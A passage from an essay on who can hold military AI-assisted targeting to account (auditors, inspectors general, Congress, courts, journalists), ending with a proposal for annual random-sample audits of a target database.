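Auditors probably have the best combination of access and independence. The Government Accountability Office found serious faults in the US target database more than five years before the Minab strike, but it examined the system as a whole and did not check whether individual entries were accurate. Inspectors general work inside their departments and can see more, but that access is of limited use if a president can dismiss them for investigating. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration has fired several inspectors general.

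Legislators have the strongest formal powers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets the House and Senate defence bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Congress can withhold money but rarely wants to during a war. Senators asked for the Minab findings in July, but the findings were not made public.

Courts have helped people wronged by civil agencies, including Robodebt's victims and Robert Williams in Detroit. They have also heard Anthropic's complaint, because an American company with a contract can easily show how the government injured it. But American judges have generally declined to review strikes abroad, so a family in Minab is much less likely to get a hearing than Anthropic, whose model may have helped find the target.

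Journalists established much of what the public knows about Minab, Kabul and Lavender, but they depend on visible results and can't tell from a strike's damage what was on an operator's screen. In some cases the military may not know either. When reporters and others asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had killed civilians and reportedly used AI, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If that is true, either the logs don't exist or nobody can connect them to particular strikes, so even an investigator with every clearance couldn't find out. Only someone with access to the logs could show that the Pentagon's answer was false.

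Public tests of the models can't fill the gap because they rarely reproduce the time pressure and chain of command in a headquarters. Dorsey and a co-author argue that evaluators should examine the people and the software together.

Some useful checks are possible despite secrecy. Each year, cleared auditors could draw 200 records at random from a target database and check whether each was still correct. At two hours a record, this would take one analyst about ten weeks. If 26 of the 200 were wrong, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that roughly 8% to 18% of all records in the database were wrong. They could publish that range without identifying any target, and a legislature could compare it with the next year's. The June proposals in the House and Senate, as Just Security describes them, include records, reviews and incident reports, but no audit of this kind.
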